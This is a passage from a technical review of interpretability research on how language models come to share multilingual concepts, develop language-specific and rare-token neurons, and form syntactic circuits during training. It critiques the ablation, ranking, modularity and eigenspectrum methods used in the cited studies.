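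*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained mainly on European languages. In one example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its internal vectors for that word with the average of its vectors for "mill" in two other prompts, one translating from Spanish into English and the other from Polish into Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the vectors from those prompts must carry a meaning that French output can use. From early in pre-training, this worked about as well as asking the model to translate the word directly, or better, for most language pairs. The result supports the idea that languages share meanings in the model, but because the experiment replaces whole vectors, it doesn't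 show that they share individual neurons.

### Translated sentences, shared scripts and the choice of languages

Riemenschneider and Frank's test sentences are translations of the same English originals, which could inflate the agreement between languages. For example, if many of the earthquake sentences give a magnitude or a death toll, a neuron that responds to digits will score well for "earthquake" in every language, and the correlation between languages will rise as the model develops better digit neurons. Using different English originals for each language would remove this effect. It would also help to subtract the overlap between, say, "earthquake" in Spanish and "joy" in French, as the overlap gap does for domains.

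Studies with other kinds of text make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The words in *When Meanings Meet* came from human translators. In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) used published translations of 100 Bible verses. Even after subtracting the similarity between verses with different meanings, they found that activations for the same verse in different languages became more alike as the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM trained.

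Wang and colleagues avoided translation by using sentences originally collected in each language and labelled for grammar. For each language, they found the 50 hidden dimensions that carried the most information about a feature such as number or gender, then compared these dimensions across languages. The overlap generally grew during training but fell almost to zero at step 600,000 in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM and at step 400,000 in the 1.1-billion-parameter one. Both models also got worse at English tasks at those checkpoints, so the problem was more general, either in training or in saving the checkpoint. The larger model later recovered. Riemenschneider and Frank's measurements on the smaller model stop at step 400,000, before the overlap fell.

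Shared script is harder to rule out as an explanation, because languages with the same alphabet also share tokens. In Riemenschneider and Frank's own model, the languages split early into Cyrillic and Latin-script groups. But Germanic and Romance languages agreed with each other more than with Zulu or Swahili, which also use Latin script. In BLOOM, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam agreed strongly even though each has its own script. Script therefore explains some of the pattern, but whether languages are related seems to matter too.

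The two effects may also come at different times. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. After 9.5 billion tokens, the model could repeat a given word 94% of the time. When asked to translate, it often copied the word, which gives the right answer when both languages spell it the same way, as with Spanish and Portuguese "incorrectamente". After around 11 billion tokens, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations. Early agreement between neurons could likewise come mostly from shared tokens, and later agreement from meaning. Plotting Riemenschneider and Frank's scores separately for language pairs with the same script and with different scripts would test this.

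The choice of languages affects the results too, sometimes through the arithmetic of the measure. Zeng and colleagues assign a neuron to a language if its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its average over nine languages. For a neuron that contributes equally to $m$ of $L$ languages and nothing to the others, that distance is

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{L-m}{m}}$$

With nine languages, a neuron for Spanish alone scores 2.83 and passes the threshold, but one shared equally by Spanish and Portuguese scores 1.87 and is assigned to neither. Zeng and colleagues found that Spanish had 1.5% of the neurons and Arabic 9.4%, and suggest that languages as different as Arabic are harder for the model to align. But Arabic also has no close relative among the nine, which could help explain its larger share. The total number of assigned neurons fell during training, which could partly reflect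 neurons becoming shared by just two related languages. Their other measure, which has no such threshold, is the difference between the similarity of activations within a language and between languages. This difference also shrank.

The same problem affects counts based on entropy. Gurgurov and colleagues tested 21 languages in Meta's Llama 3.1 and found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, but only about 380 each for Swedish and Danish, which shared 290 of them. A neuron that fires equally in all six Germanic languages and no others has an entropy of $\ln 6$, or 1.79, so it is much less likely to qualify than one that fires only in Tibetan. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) used a measure that scores each language independently and found largely different neurons in the same models.

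The choice of words may matter as much, since all of Riemenschneider and Frank's senses are nouns. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds that models predict content words through middle-layer features common to five languages, but predict English prepositions through language-specific features. Merging among nouns is therefore little evidence that grammatical words merge too.

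### How layers diverge while concepts merge

In Riemenschneider and Frank's tests of the 560-million-parameter BLOOM at step 1,000, a classifier given one token's vector could identify the input language at any layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy at the first layer had dropped to 57%. Across the later layers, accuracy rose up to layer 5, fell until layer 14, and returned to its earlier level in the last layers. The layers therefore became less alike while neurons for the same concept merged.

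Both changes can come from one process. Suppose that early in training every layer has separate neurons for "house", "casa" and "maison". The language is then easy to detect in any layer, and the layers resemble each other. Later in training, the first layers convert the three words into a common representation, the middle layers work with it, and the last layers turn it back into a word of the right language. Neurons in the middle layers now respond to all three words, so the language is harder to detect there, but the last layers must still distinguish the words. The layers differ more from each other because neurons in the middle layers have become less specific.

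The middle layers may still encode the language despite the lower accuracy, because the signal may be too weak for the classifier to learn from only 80 training sentences per language. Different methods can also date such changes differently. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) estimates which language dominates inside a model in two ways, directly from the vectors and by converting intermediate layers' vectors into words. The two estimates agreed poorly throughout the training of OLMo and of Apertus, another open model. In OLMo, the estimate taken directly from the vectors was stable from the earliest checkpoint tested, while the word-based estimate took the first 20% to 30% of training to settle.

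The number of language-specific neurons in a model can grow even when languages share neurons in the middle layers, provided the sharing is confined there. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on English and Finnish and scored each neuron by how well it separated the two languages. In the finished models, close to 60% of neurons in layers 14 and 15 of 24 had an average precision of at most 0.55 for both languages, where a random ordering would score 0.5. The most language-specific neurons were in the first and last few layers. The number of language-specific neurons fell quickly at the start of training, then rose until the end with no sign of levelling off. The representations of the two languages had begun to align in the middle layers by step 5,000.

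So the number of language neurons can rise even as sharing increases, and Leino and Tiedemann themselves doubt that such counts are a good measure of alignment. Their result also seems to conflict with the shrinking language regions that Zeng and colleagues report. The models and measures differ too much to say which trend is more typical.

### The compression hypothesis

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the merging to limited capacity. A model with too few parameters to store everything separately for each language has to learn representations that work for several languages at once. For example, storing 1,000 facts separately in 16 languages would take 16,000 entries, while storing them as shared concepts would take 1,000, plus a way to convert words to concepts and back, which the model could reuse for every further fact.

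One rival explanation is that models learn the correspondence from translated text in their training data. To test this, Leino and Tiedemann trained four models with translated sentence pairs as 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text. The pairs may have sped up sharing early on, and the models that had them ended with slightly fewer language-specific neurons. But overall alignment ended about the same in all four, even with ten billion tokens of translations added. The 0% model may still have seen a few translations, since ordinary web text probably contains some.

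If limited capacity causes languages to share neurons, smaller models should share more. Wang and colleagues found the most overlap in their smallest BLOOM model for most of training, but chance could explain part of the difference. They selected 50 hidden dimensions in every model, and two random sets of 50 overlap on average by 4.9% in the smallest model, which has 1,024 dimensions, and by 2.4% in the largest, which has 2,048. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger BLOOM models responding less to the language of a text and more to its meaning.

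That counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. A larger model might still share more because it learns the languages better, even though its extra capacity makes sharing less necessary. Or capacity may matter little, and training may reuse an existing English feature for Spanish because this lowers the loss faster than building a new one. A fairer test would compare models of several widths, trained on the same text until they reached the same loss in every language.

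### A German neuron and the neurons that came to depend on it

Some language neurons stay specific. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron that responds to German, neuron 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training text is mostly English. They compared German and English text from the European Parliament, which keeps subject and style similar, and used F1 scores to measure how well each neuron's activation separated the two languages.

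Quirke and colleagues found that German neurons appeared in large numbers around checkpoint 10, which is step 512 if they number all 154 Pythia checkpoints from zero. At some point, 229 neurons reached an F1 of 0.85, but most lost their preference for German within about five checkpoints, and removing them hardly affected the loss. Neuron 669 kept improving and reached an F1 of 0.97 by checkpoint 30, or step 20,000 on the same numbering. The early drop in language-specific neurons that Leino and Tiedemann reported may be the end of a similar burst.

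The model depended on neuron 669 only later. When Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text, the loss on German text rose by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. Part of the effect is direct, since the neuron's output weights raise the probability of common German tokens. The rest goes through neurons in later layers that detect the start of a frequent German trigram (a sequence of three tokens) and make the token that completes it more likely.

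The model had learned to predict these trigrams by about checkpoint 10, around the time it learned to detect German. At that stage, holding neuron 669 at a fixed value had almost no effect on the trigram predictions, but in the finished model it more than doubled their loss. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning one that forms by connecting parts that already work separately. The connection grew gradually and barely improved the trigram predictions. They suspect that the connection reduces interference, because a trigram neuron that depends on the German signal is less likely to fire by mistake on English text. Comparing the loss on English text with and without the connection would test that idea more directly.

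The way the trigrams were chosen exaggerates the growth measured on them. Quirke and colleagues chose the 189 trigrams partly because the trained model depended on neuron 669 to predict them, so a rise from earlier checkpoints was likely. The increase from 0.4% to over 10% on German text in general is better evidence, though they also chose neuron 669 itself for its large effect.

In this case, a neuron was almost fully selective long before the model made much use of it. The same could be true of shared concept neurons. The growing agreement that Riemenschneider and Frank measured shows when neurons began to respond to several languages, but the model may have come to rely on them considerably later. Ablating the Spanish earthquake neurons at every checkpoint and measuring the loss on French earthquake sentences would show when the model began to rely on them.

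### Why newer models are not later checkpoints

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, report increasing sharing across 20 released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series. They tested English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. A neuron, which for them is any row or column of a weight matrix, is related to a language if removing it changes the model's output vector by more than a set amount on text in that language. Neurons related to all six languages are "shared", and a language's other related neurons are "exclusive". With $N_\ell$ for the neurons related to language $\ell$ and $N_{\text{shared}}$ for those related to all $L$ languages,

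$$\text{shared neuron ratio}=\frac{|N_{\text{shared}}|}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}|N_\ell\setminus N_{\text{shared}}|}$$

Across successive generations of similarly sized models, the ratio rose along with scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. Removing shared neurons also did more damage per neuron than removing exclusive ones, and this difference grew across generations.

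A neuron related to five of the six languages still counts as exclusive, so the ratio depends heavily on the model's weakest language. If a new model is much better at Swahili, neurons already related to the other five languages may become "shared" all at once. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a group such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B has only three members. Three unrelated points would reach a correlation of 0.92 about one time in eight, although several groups are less likely to average that much by chance.

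Chen and colleagues compare model generations, each of which normally starts from new random weights, so no exclusive neuron in Qwen1.5 can have become a shared one in Qwen2. Their description of exclusive neurons losing influence while shared ones evolve reads as if they had followed one network over time. Developers also change the training data, the tokeniser and the architecture between releases. Adding more Thai and Swahili text, for example, could raise the ratio even if sharing never increases during any single training run. Computing the same ratio on the 26 EuroLLM checkpoints would show whether sharing increases during training.

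## Removing neurons one at a time: the rare-token studies

Quirke and colleagues' German neuron was almost fully selective long before the model depended on it, so recordings of activations may not show when dependence begins. Ablation measures dependence directly. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, ablated neurons in several Pythia and GPT-2 models one at a time to find those that matter for rare tokens. They worked only on the last feed-forward layer, whose output the model converts into token probabilities without further layers.

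### From an ablation to a ranked curve

Liu and colleagues sampled 25,088 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. They kept only tokens that were correctly spelled English words and less frequent than the median in the training data.

Next, they took each neuron $i$ in turn and fixed its activation $n_i$ at its average, $\bar n_i$, over a reference set of text. If $x$ is the vector that leaves the last layer, the ablation changes it to

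$$\tilde x^{(i)}=x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,w_i^{\mathrm{out}}$$

The neuron's influence is the average absolute change in loss over the rare tokens $t$:

$$\Delta(i)=\mathbb{E}_t\left|L(t)-L^{(i)}(t)\right|$$

Here $L(t)$ is the intact model's loss on token $t$, and $L^{(i)}(t)$ is the loss with neuron $i$'s activation held at its average. A neuron scores high if its activation is often far from its average and its output weights let that difference change the prediction. A neuron whose activation never changes scores zero.

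Liu and colleagues then sorted the neurons from most to least influential and plotted influence against rank, both on logarithmic scales. If influence falls as a power of rank, the plot is a straight line with slope $-\kappa$. They fitted such a line to the middle ranks and measured how far each neuron lay above or below it:

$$\log\Delta(r)\approx-\kappa\log r+\beta,\qquad \delta(r)=\log\Delta(r)-\left(-\kappa\log r+\beta\right)$$

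With natural logarithms, a deviation $\delta$ of 0.5 means that a neuron has 1.65 times the influence that the line predicts for its rank.

In Pythia-410M, whose last layer has 4,096 neurons, the curve had three parts. The most influential 1.7%, or about 70 neurons, lay above the line. Liu and colleagues call these plateau, or rare-token, neurons. Roughly the next 11% followed the line, and the influence of the remaining 87.4% fell off much faster. The team found the boundaries by running a change-point method on the slope and checking the results by eye.

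The name "plateau" is slightly misleading, because the curve does not level off. Liu and colleagues describe the curve for these neurons as having the same slope as in the middle range but at a higher level. They also report that the deviation is largest for the top-ranked neurons, so the curve must get steeper towards the top.

The plateau grew during training. At early checkpoints, the line fitted even the top neurons. Later, about the first four neurons rose above it, and late in training about the first 20 did. However, like the overlap gap, the curve would look the same even if completely different neurons were at the top at each checkpoint.

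The late growth in the neurons' influence may be partly because models learn rare tokens late. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the average time at which a model learns a token rises steadily with the token's rarity. Neurons can contribute little to a prediction that the model has not yet learned to make, so their influence would grow somewhat even without specialisation.

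### No plateau for common tokens

In a second paper, *Distributed Specialization* (September 2025), Liu, Wang and Li ran the same analysis on common tokens and found a smooth decline with no plateau. Their argument depends on this comparison, because a plateau that appeared for all tokens would have nothing to do with rarity. They found the same contrast between rare and common tokens in three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) also reports it for GPT-2 XL and Pythia models.

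The three papers define rare tokens differently:

| Paper | Rare tokens | Common tokens | Size of plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | Below the median frequency, correctly spelled English words | Not compared | 1.7% in Pythia-410M |
| *Distributed Specialization* | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest | Above the 15th percentile | About 1% |
| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Below the median; in the appendix, under 100 occurrences | Above the median; in the appendix, over 10,000 occurrences | Top 15 to 20 neurons |

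Tokens between the 15th percentile and the median therefore counted as rare in the first paper and common in the second. Liu and colleagues say the pattern holds at several thresholds. But they excluded the rarest tokens because their results for these tokens were inconsistent. A mechanism for rare tokens should be clearest on the rarest ones.

The shape of the curve also does not show that rare and common tokens rely on different neurons. The same 20 neurons could rank highest for both, with effects far larger than the other neurons' for rare tokens and only slightly larger for common tokens. Liu describes the plateau neurons as largely inactive on common tokens. A more direct test would be to measure how much the two top groups overlap, or how much removing the rare-token group harms the prediction of common tokens.

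Such a test matters because a difference in structure can easily be mistaken for a difference in function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that are enough to do a task. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the text, using tokens from one of four frequency bands. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, which looked like specialisation by frequency. Yet connections found for one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this "phantom specialization". They did not test individual neurons, so their result does not refute the rare-token studies.

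### Curves that bend by themselves

Most skewed distributions give a bent curve when sorted and plotted on logarithmic scales. For example, if the logarithms of 4,096 influences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 (a log-normal distribution), the slope is about −0.6 at rank 10, −0.9 at rank 100, −1.6 at rank 1,000 and −4.4 at rank 3,000. A short stretch in the middle looks straight and the curve then falls rapidly, although all the values come from one population. The rapid fall in influence across 87.4% of the neurons therefore needs no special explanation.

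A straight stretch is also weak evidence for a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, testing whether the power law fits, and then comparing it with alternatives such as the log-normal. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, likewise found that fitting a line on logarithmic scales gives biased results. Ranked plots give less biased estimates than some other plots, but their standard errors can still be misleading. When Clauset and colleagues fitted a line to the ranked values of artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, they got 2.487. That error of 0.013 is about 40 times the standard error the fit gave, which was 0.0003.

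The plateau is harder to dismiss. A log-normal curve bends below the fitted line at the top, whereas the influence of the rare-token neurons lies above it. Something must lift the top ranks, and chance can do this more easily than one might expect. Liu reports deviations above 0.5 among the top 15 to 20 neurons, and a slope of $\kappa=1.84$ for common tokens. If influences were independent draws from an exact power law with that slope, the standard deviation of the logarithm at rank $r$ would be

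$$\kappa\sqrt{\sum_{j=r}^{N}\frac{1}{j^2}}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. This comes to about 0.4 at rank 20, 0.6 at rank 10 and 2.4 at rank 1. A deviation of 0.5 at rank 20 would then occur in about one network in ten. The top ranks also tend to deviate together, because each value is at least as large as the one below it, so a chance deviation looks like a raised group.

The better evidence is that the plateau appears in all six models, and only for rare tokens. Chance might produce a plateau in one network out of ten, but it could not plausibly explain all six. So some neurons probably do have unusually large effects on the loss for rare tokens, though this doesn't show what those neurons do.

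### Rare, or just badly predicted?

Models predict rare tokens poorly, and the same change inside a model can affect the loss far more when the prediction is poor. The last layer gives every token a score, or logit, which the model turns into a probability. If a neuron adds 0.1 to the logit of the correct token, the loss falls by about $0.1\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. This is about 0.01 if $p$ is 0.9 and almost 0.1 if $p$ is 0.001.

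Not all neurons work this way. If they did, every influence would be about ten times higher for the poorly predicted token, and the curve would move up without changing shape. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the source of Liu and colleagues' ablation method, describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. These neurons have large output weights that hardly affect any logit directly. They lengthen the vector that leaves the last layer, and the model's final normalisation step then shrinks everything else in it. This moves the logits closer together, so the model becomes less confident, usually without changing the top-ranked token.

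Suppose such a neuron shrinks all logits by 1%. The loss changes by

$$-0.01\left(\sum_v p_v z_v-z_c\right)$$

where $z_v$ and $p_v$ are the logit and probability of token $v$, and $z_c$ is the logit of the correct token. If the model was confident in a wrong token and the correct one is 10 below the average in the brackets, the loss falls by 0.1. If the model predicted the correct token with near certainty, the loss hardly changes. A few general-purpose confidence neurons could therefore stand out on rare tokens and blend in on common ones, which is the pattern that Liu and colleagues found.

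Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which shift the whole prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency. One in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This is closer to a rare-token neuron, but it acts on every rare token at once and does not hold knowledge about any of them. It would be easy to check how many plateau neurons are already on these two lists. Comparing rare tokens with common tokens that the model predicts equally badly would show whether rarity matters beyond poor prediction.

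The absolute value in the score adds to the ambiguity. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.1 on half of the rare tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, its influence is 0.1, even though removing it leaves the average loss unchanged. Confidence neurons are likely to behave somewhat like this. Stolfo and colleagues describe an entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small that slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues did divide their neurons into those that boost rare tokens and those that suppress them. Ranking neurons by the signed average change would show how many help. Liu's formula, as written, takes the absolute value of the difference between two losses. If those are average losses, the neuron in the 0.1 example would score zero, so the papers' rankings may not measure the same thing.

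Ablating one neuron at a time can also hide a neuron's importance. Suppose the correct token's logit is 6 above that of its only plausible alternative, and two neurons each supply 3 of those 6 points. Removing either one raises the loss by only 0.05, because the model still strongly favours the correct token. Removing both raises it by 0.69. This happens mostly on tokens the model predicts well, so single ablations probably understate neurons' influence more on common tokens than on rare ones, and might even hide a plateau for common tokens.

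Removing neurons in groups would show whether the plateau neurons matter more together than their separate scores suggest. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masks neurons cumulatively, starting with the most important, and tracks the model's perplexity (a measure that rises with the loss). The same method could be used here, with perplexity measured separately for rare and common tokens.

### Modules or a scattered group?

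In their September paper, Liu and colleagues use three tests to argue that a group of specialised neurons is a scattered set working within the ordinary network, rather than a separate module like an expert with its own router.

The first is effective dimensionality, the smallest number of independent patterns (principal components) that together account for 95% of the variance in a group of neurons' activations across many tokens. The ratio of this number to the group's size is lower when the neurons' activations tend to rise and fall together. In five models, the ratio was 0.72 to 0.81 for the plateau neurons, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for random groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau neurons are coordinated.

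However, the ratio also falls when some neurons vary more than others. Fifty independent neurons with equal variance need 48 components, a ratio of 0.96. If ten of them have ten times the variance of the rest, 43 components are enough and the ratio falls to 0.86, even though the neurons are still independent. The plateau neurons probably do vary unequally, because the influence score is higher for neurons that stray far from their average. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance first would remove this effect. The correlations measured directly in the first paper were very weak. In Pythia-410M, the average correlation was 0.036 among boosting neurons and 0.052 among suppressing ones, against 0.007 in a random group. In GPT-2 Large, the boosting neurons were less correlated than the random group.

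The second test looks for clusters in a network that links neurons with related activations. Neurons in a layer have no physical position, so "spatial" clustering, as the papers call it, refers to this network. An algorithm divides it into communities and computes the modularity

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right]\mathbb{1}[c_i=c_j]$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of neuron $i$'s links, $m$ is the total for the whole network, and the last factor is 1 when both neurons are in the same community and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is high when links are stronger within communities than the neurons' totals would predict.

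The results conflict:

| | Plateau neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M (Liu) | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 XL (Liu) | 0.07 and 0.11 | 0.09 |

The first five rows come from Liu and colleagues, who saw no consistent clustering in them because only the difference for Pythia-2.8B was statistically significant. But the plateau neurons scored higher in all five models, which would happen by chance only one time in 32. Liu built the network from correlations instead of mutual information and found no difference. So for GPT-2 XL, whether the plateau neurons cluster depends on how one defines a link.

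Neither version tests the modular view, because the network contains only the plateau neurons. If they all formed one tight module, the best division would be a single community, and $Q$ would be zero. A high $Q$ would mean that the group splits into several modules. Testing whether the rare-token neurons form a module of their own would require building the network from every neuron in the layer and checking whether they fall into the same community.

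The third test was for dedicated routes through the attention layers. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89 and were about equally concentrated. In Pythia-410M, removing the single most important attention head reduced the plateau neurons' activation by 7.8%, hardly more than the 7.1% for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42%. So no single head carries the signal for rare tokens. Several heads together might still form a dedicated route, but showing this would require checking whether removing them affects plateau neurons more than other neurons.

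The first two tests and the weight measurements below compare plateau neurons with random ones. Most random neurons have almost no influence, so any influential neurons might show the same differences, whether or not they affect rare tokens. The neurons with the most influence on common tokens would be a much better control.

### The weight spectrum

Liu and colleagues also looked for specialisation in the weights themselves. They stacked the weight vectors of a group $\mathcal{G}$ into a matrix $W_{\mathcal G}$, with one row per neuron and $d$ columns, and computed the group's correlation matrix:

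$$\Xi_{\mathcal G}=\frac{1}{d}W_{\mathcal G}W_{\mathcal G}^{\top}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix show how the weights are spread over different directions. If the neurons point in unrelated directions and have similar lengths, the eigenvalues are all fairly similar. If many neurons share a few directions, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and the distribution has a heavy tail. The Hill estimator measures this from the $k$ largest eigenvalues, $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_k$:

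$$\alpha_{\mathrm{Hill}}=\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_k}\right]^{-1}$$

A lower estimate means a heavier tail. With three eigenvalues of 8, 4 and 2, the average logarithm of their ratios to the smallest is 0.69, and the estimate is 1.4. With eigenvalues of 2.4, 2.2 and 2, the estimate is 11.

The interpretation comes from heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a partly empirical theory that training builds correlations into the weights and so produces heavy tails. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used it in *AlphaPruning* to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a language model. They removed fewer from layers with heavier tails, which are better trained according to the theory. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to small groups of neurons within one layer and take a heavier tail as a sign of functional specialisation.

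In the first paper's five models, the estimate ranged from 1.57 to 4.30 for the boosting and suppressing groups and from 6.37 to 9.33 for random neurons. The specialised neurons' estimates fluctuated during training but, after an initial phase, stayed below those of random neurons. A conference abstract, also titled *Distributed Specialization*, reports that the separation grew throughout training.

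Part of this range comes from the shape of the matrices. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, show that the ratio of rows to columns alone changes how heavy the tail looks, even for random weights. The random groups in the five models fit this well:

| Model | Columns ($d$) | Estimate for random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 6.37 |
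| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 6.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 7.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 8.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 9.33 |

Across both families, a wider model always has a higher estimate, so a larger gap between specialised and random neurons in a wider model is not evidence of stronger specialisation. Comparisons within a single model, including between its checkpoints, are fair as long as the groups are the same size.

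The estimates are also uncertain, because a group of 50 neurons has only 50 eigenvalues and the estimator uses only some of them. In the notation here, Clauset and colleagues give a standard error of $\alpha_{\mathrm{Hill}}/\sqrt{k}$. With $k=25$, the standard error in Pythia-410M would be 1.5 for the random neurons' estimate of 7.56 and 0.8 for the boosting neurons' estimate of 3.80. The difference between the estimates would be just over two standard errors. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent values and the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent. Repeating the estimate on 1,000 random groups would give a better guide. Still, all ten specialised groups had lower values than the random group in their model, so the difference is probably real.

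However, a few long weight vectors could also produce a heavier tail, even if the neurons share no structure. If 50 weight vectors point in unrelated directions but ten are three times as long as the others, ten eigenvalues will be about nine times as large as the rest. Entropy neurons have unusually long output weights, so a few of them in the group could have this effect. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would rule out this explanation.

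A low estimate also does not show that the tail follows a power law, because the estimator returns a number for any data. For a power law, the estimate would stay constant over a range of cut-offs. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, varied the cut-off in several trained image networks and mostly found no such range. They did find learned information in a few of the largest singular values, which suggests a simpler explanation of the rare-token result, that the neurons share a few directions. In Pythia-410M, the average cosine similarity between weight vectors was 0.11 for boosting neurons, 0.13 for suppressing neurons and 0.05 for random neurons.

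Liu and colleagues also leave out the leading "1 +" in Lu and colleagues' formula, so all their values are lower by one. This does not affect comparisons between groups, but it matters when they cite a threshold of 2 for heavy tails.

### A phase transition only by analogy

Liu and colleagues suggest that the boundary between the middle range and the rapid decline may be a second-order phase transition. In physics, the first derivative of a system's free energy is continuous at such a transition but the second derivative jumps, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. They report that the slope of the influence curve changes continuously at the boundary, while its rate of change appears to jump.

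Their way of measuring the slope could by itself produce the reported signature, a continuous slope whose rate of change jumps. They estimate the slope at rank $r$ by comparing the influence there with the influence at rank $e\,r$, about 2.7 times further down. Suppose the true curve has a corner at rank 150, where its slope drops abruptly from −1 to −4. The estimated slope would stay at −1 up to rank 55, then fall steadily to −4 at rank 150.

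The boundary is also a feature of the ranking at one checkpoint rather than an event in training, where the plateau grew gradually. The papers don't show a quantity that acts like free energy or a transition that becomes sharper in larger models, and both would be needed for the term to be more than an analogy.

### One training run per model

None of the rare-token papers reports repeating its analysis on models trained with different seeds. Liu's 100 random seeds were for the algorithm that finds communities, which was run on the same trained model each time. The plateau appears in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, so it is not peculiar to one network, but these results don't show how much its size or timing would vary if the same model were trained again.

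Findings about rare tokens from a single training run may not hold for other seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of PolyPythias models that differ only in their seed. The runs ended up with similar predictions on frequent tokens, but on infrequent tokens they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began, even though each model had improved. The neurons behind those predictions could easily differ between runs too. Since PolyPythias includes repeat runs of Pythia-410M, researchers could check the influence curves on those runs without training a new model.

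## Interventions on grammar and factual recall

The rare-token studies measured how strongly a neuron affects predictions for a whole class of words, but they don't show what it contributes to any of those predictions. Grammar allows a more precise test, because researchers can change one property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular, and check only the prediction that depends on it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues used this approach in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) to follow a single grammatical rule through training, down to individual neurons.

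### Swapping activations within minimal pairs

An English verb agrees with its subject, even when another noun is closer. "The key to the cabinets is" and "the keys to the cabinet are" are both correct, and a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get both wrong. But both nouns change between singular and plural in these examples. Finding where a model stores whether the subject is singular or plural requires a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the property being studied, such as "the key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinets".

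Yao and colleagues call one sentence of each pair the base, $b$, and the other the source, $s$. The agreement gap measures how strongly the model prefers the verb that is correct for the base. If the base is "the key to the cabinets", then

$$G^{b}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid b)}{p(\text{are}\mid b)}\right],\qquad G^{s}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid s)}{p(\text{are}\mid s)}\right]$$

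where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pairs, each with its own verbs. In a model that has learned agreement, $G^b$ is positive and $G^s$ negative. For the finished pythia-1b, the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, they are +3.48 and −3.48, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

Now let $C$ be a set of neurons or attention heads. While the model reads the base sentence, the researchers replace the activations of $C$ in one of two ways. Using their average over many sentences removes what they carry about this particular subject. Using their values from the source sentence makes $C$ signal a plural subject while the model is reading a singular one. The two scores are

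$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G^b-G^{C\leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b},\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C)=\frac{G^b-G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b-G^s}$$

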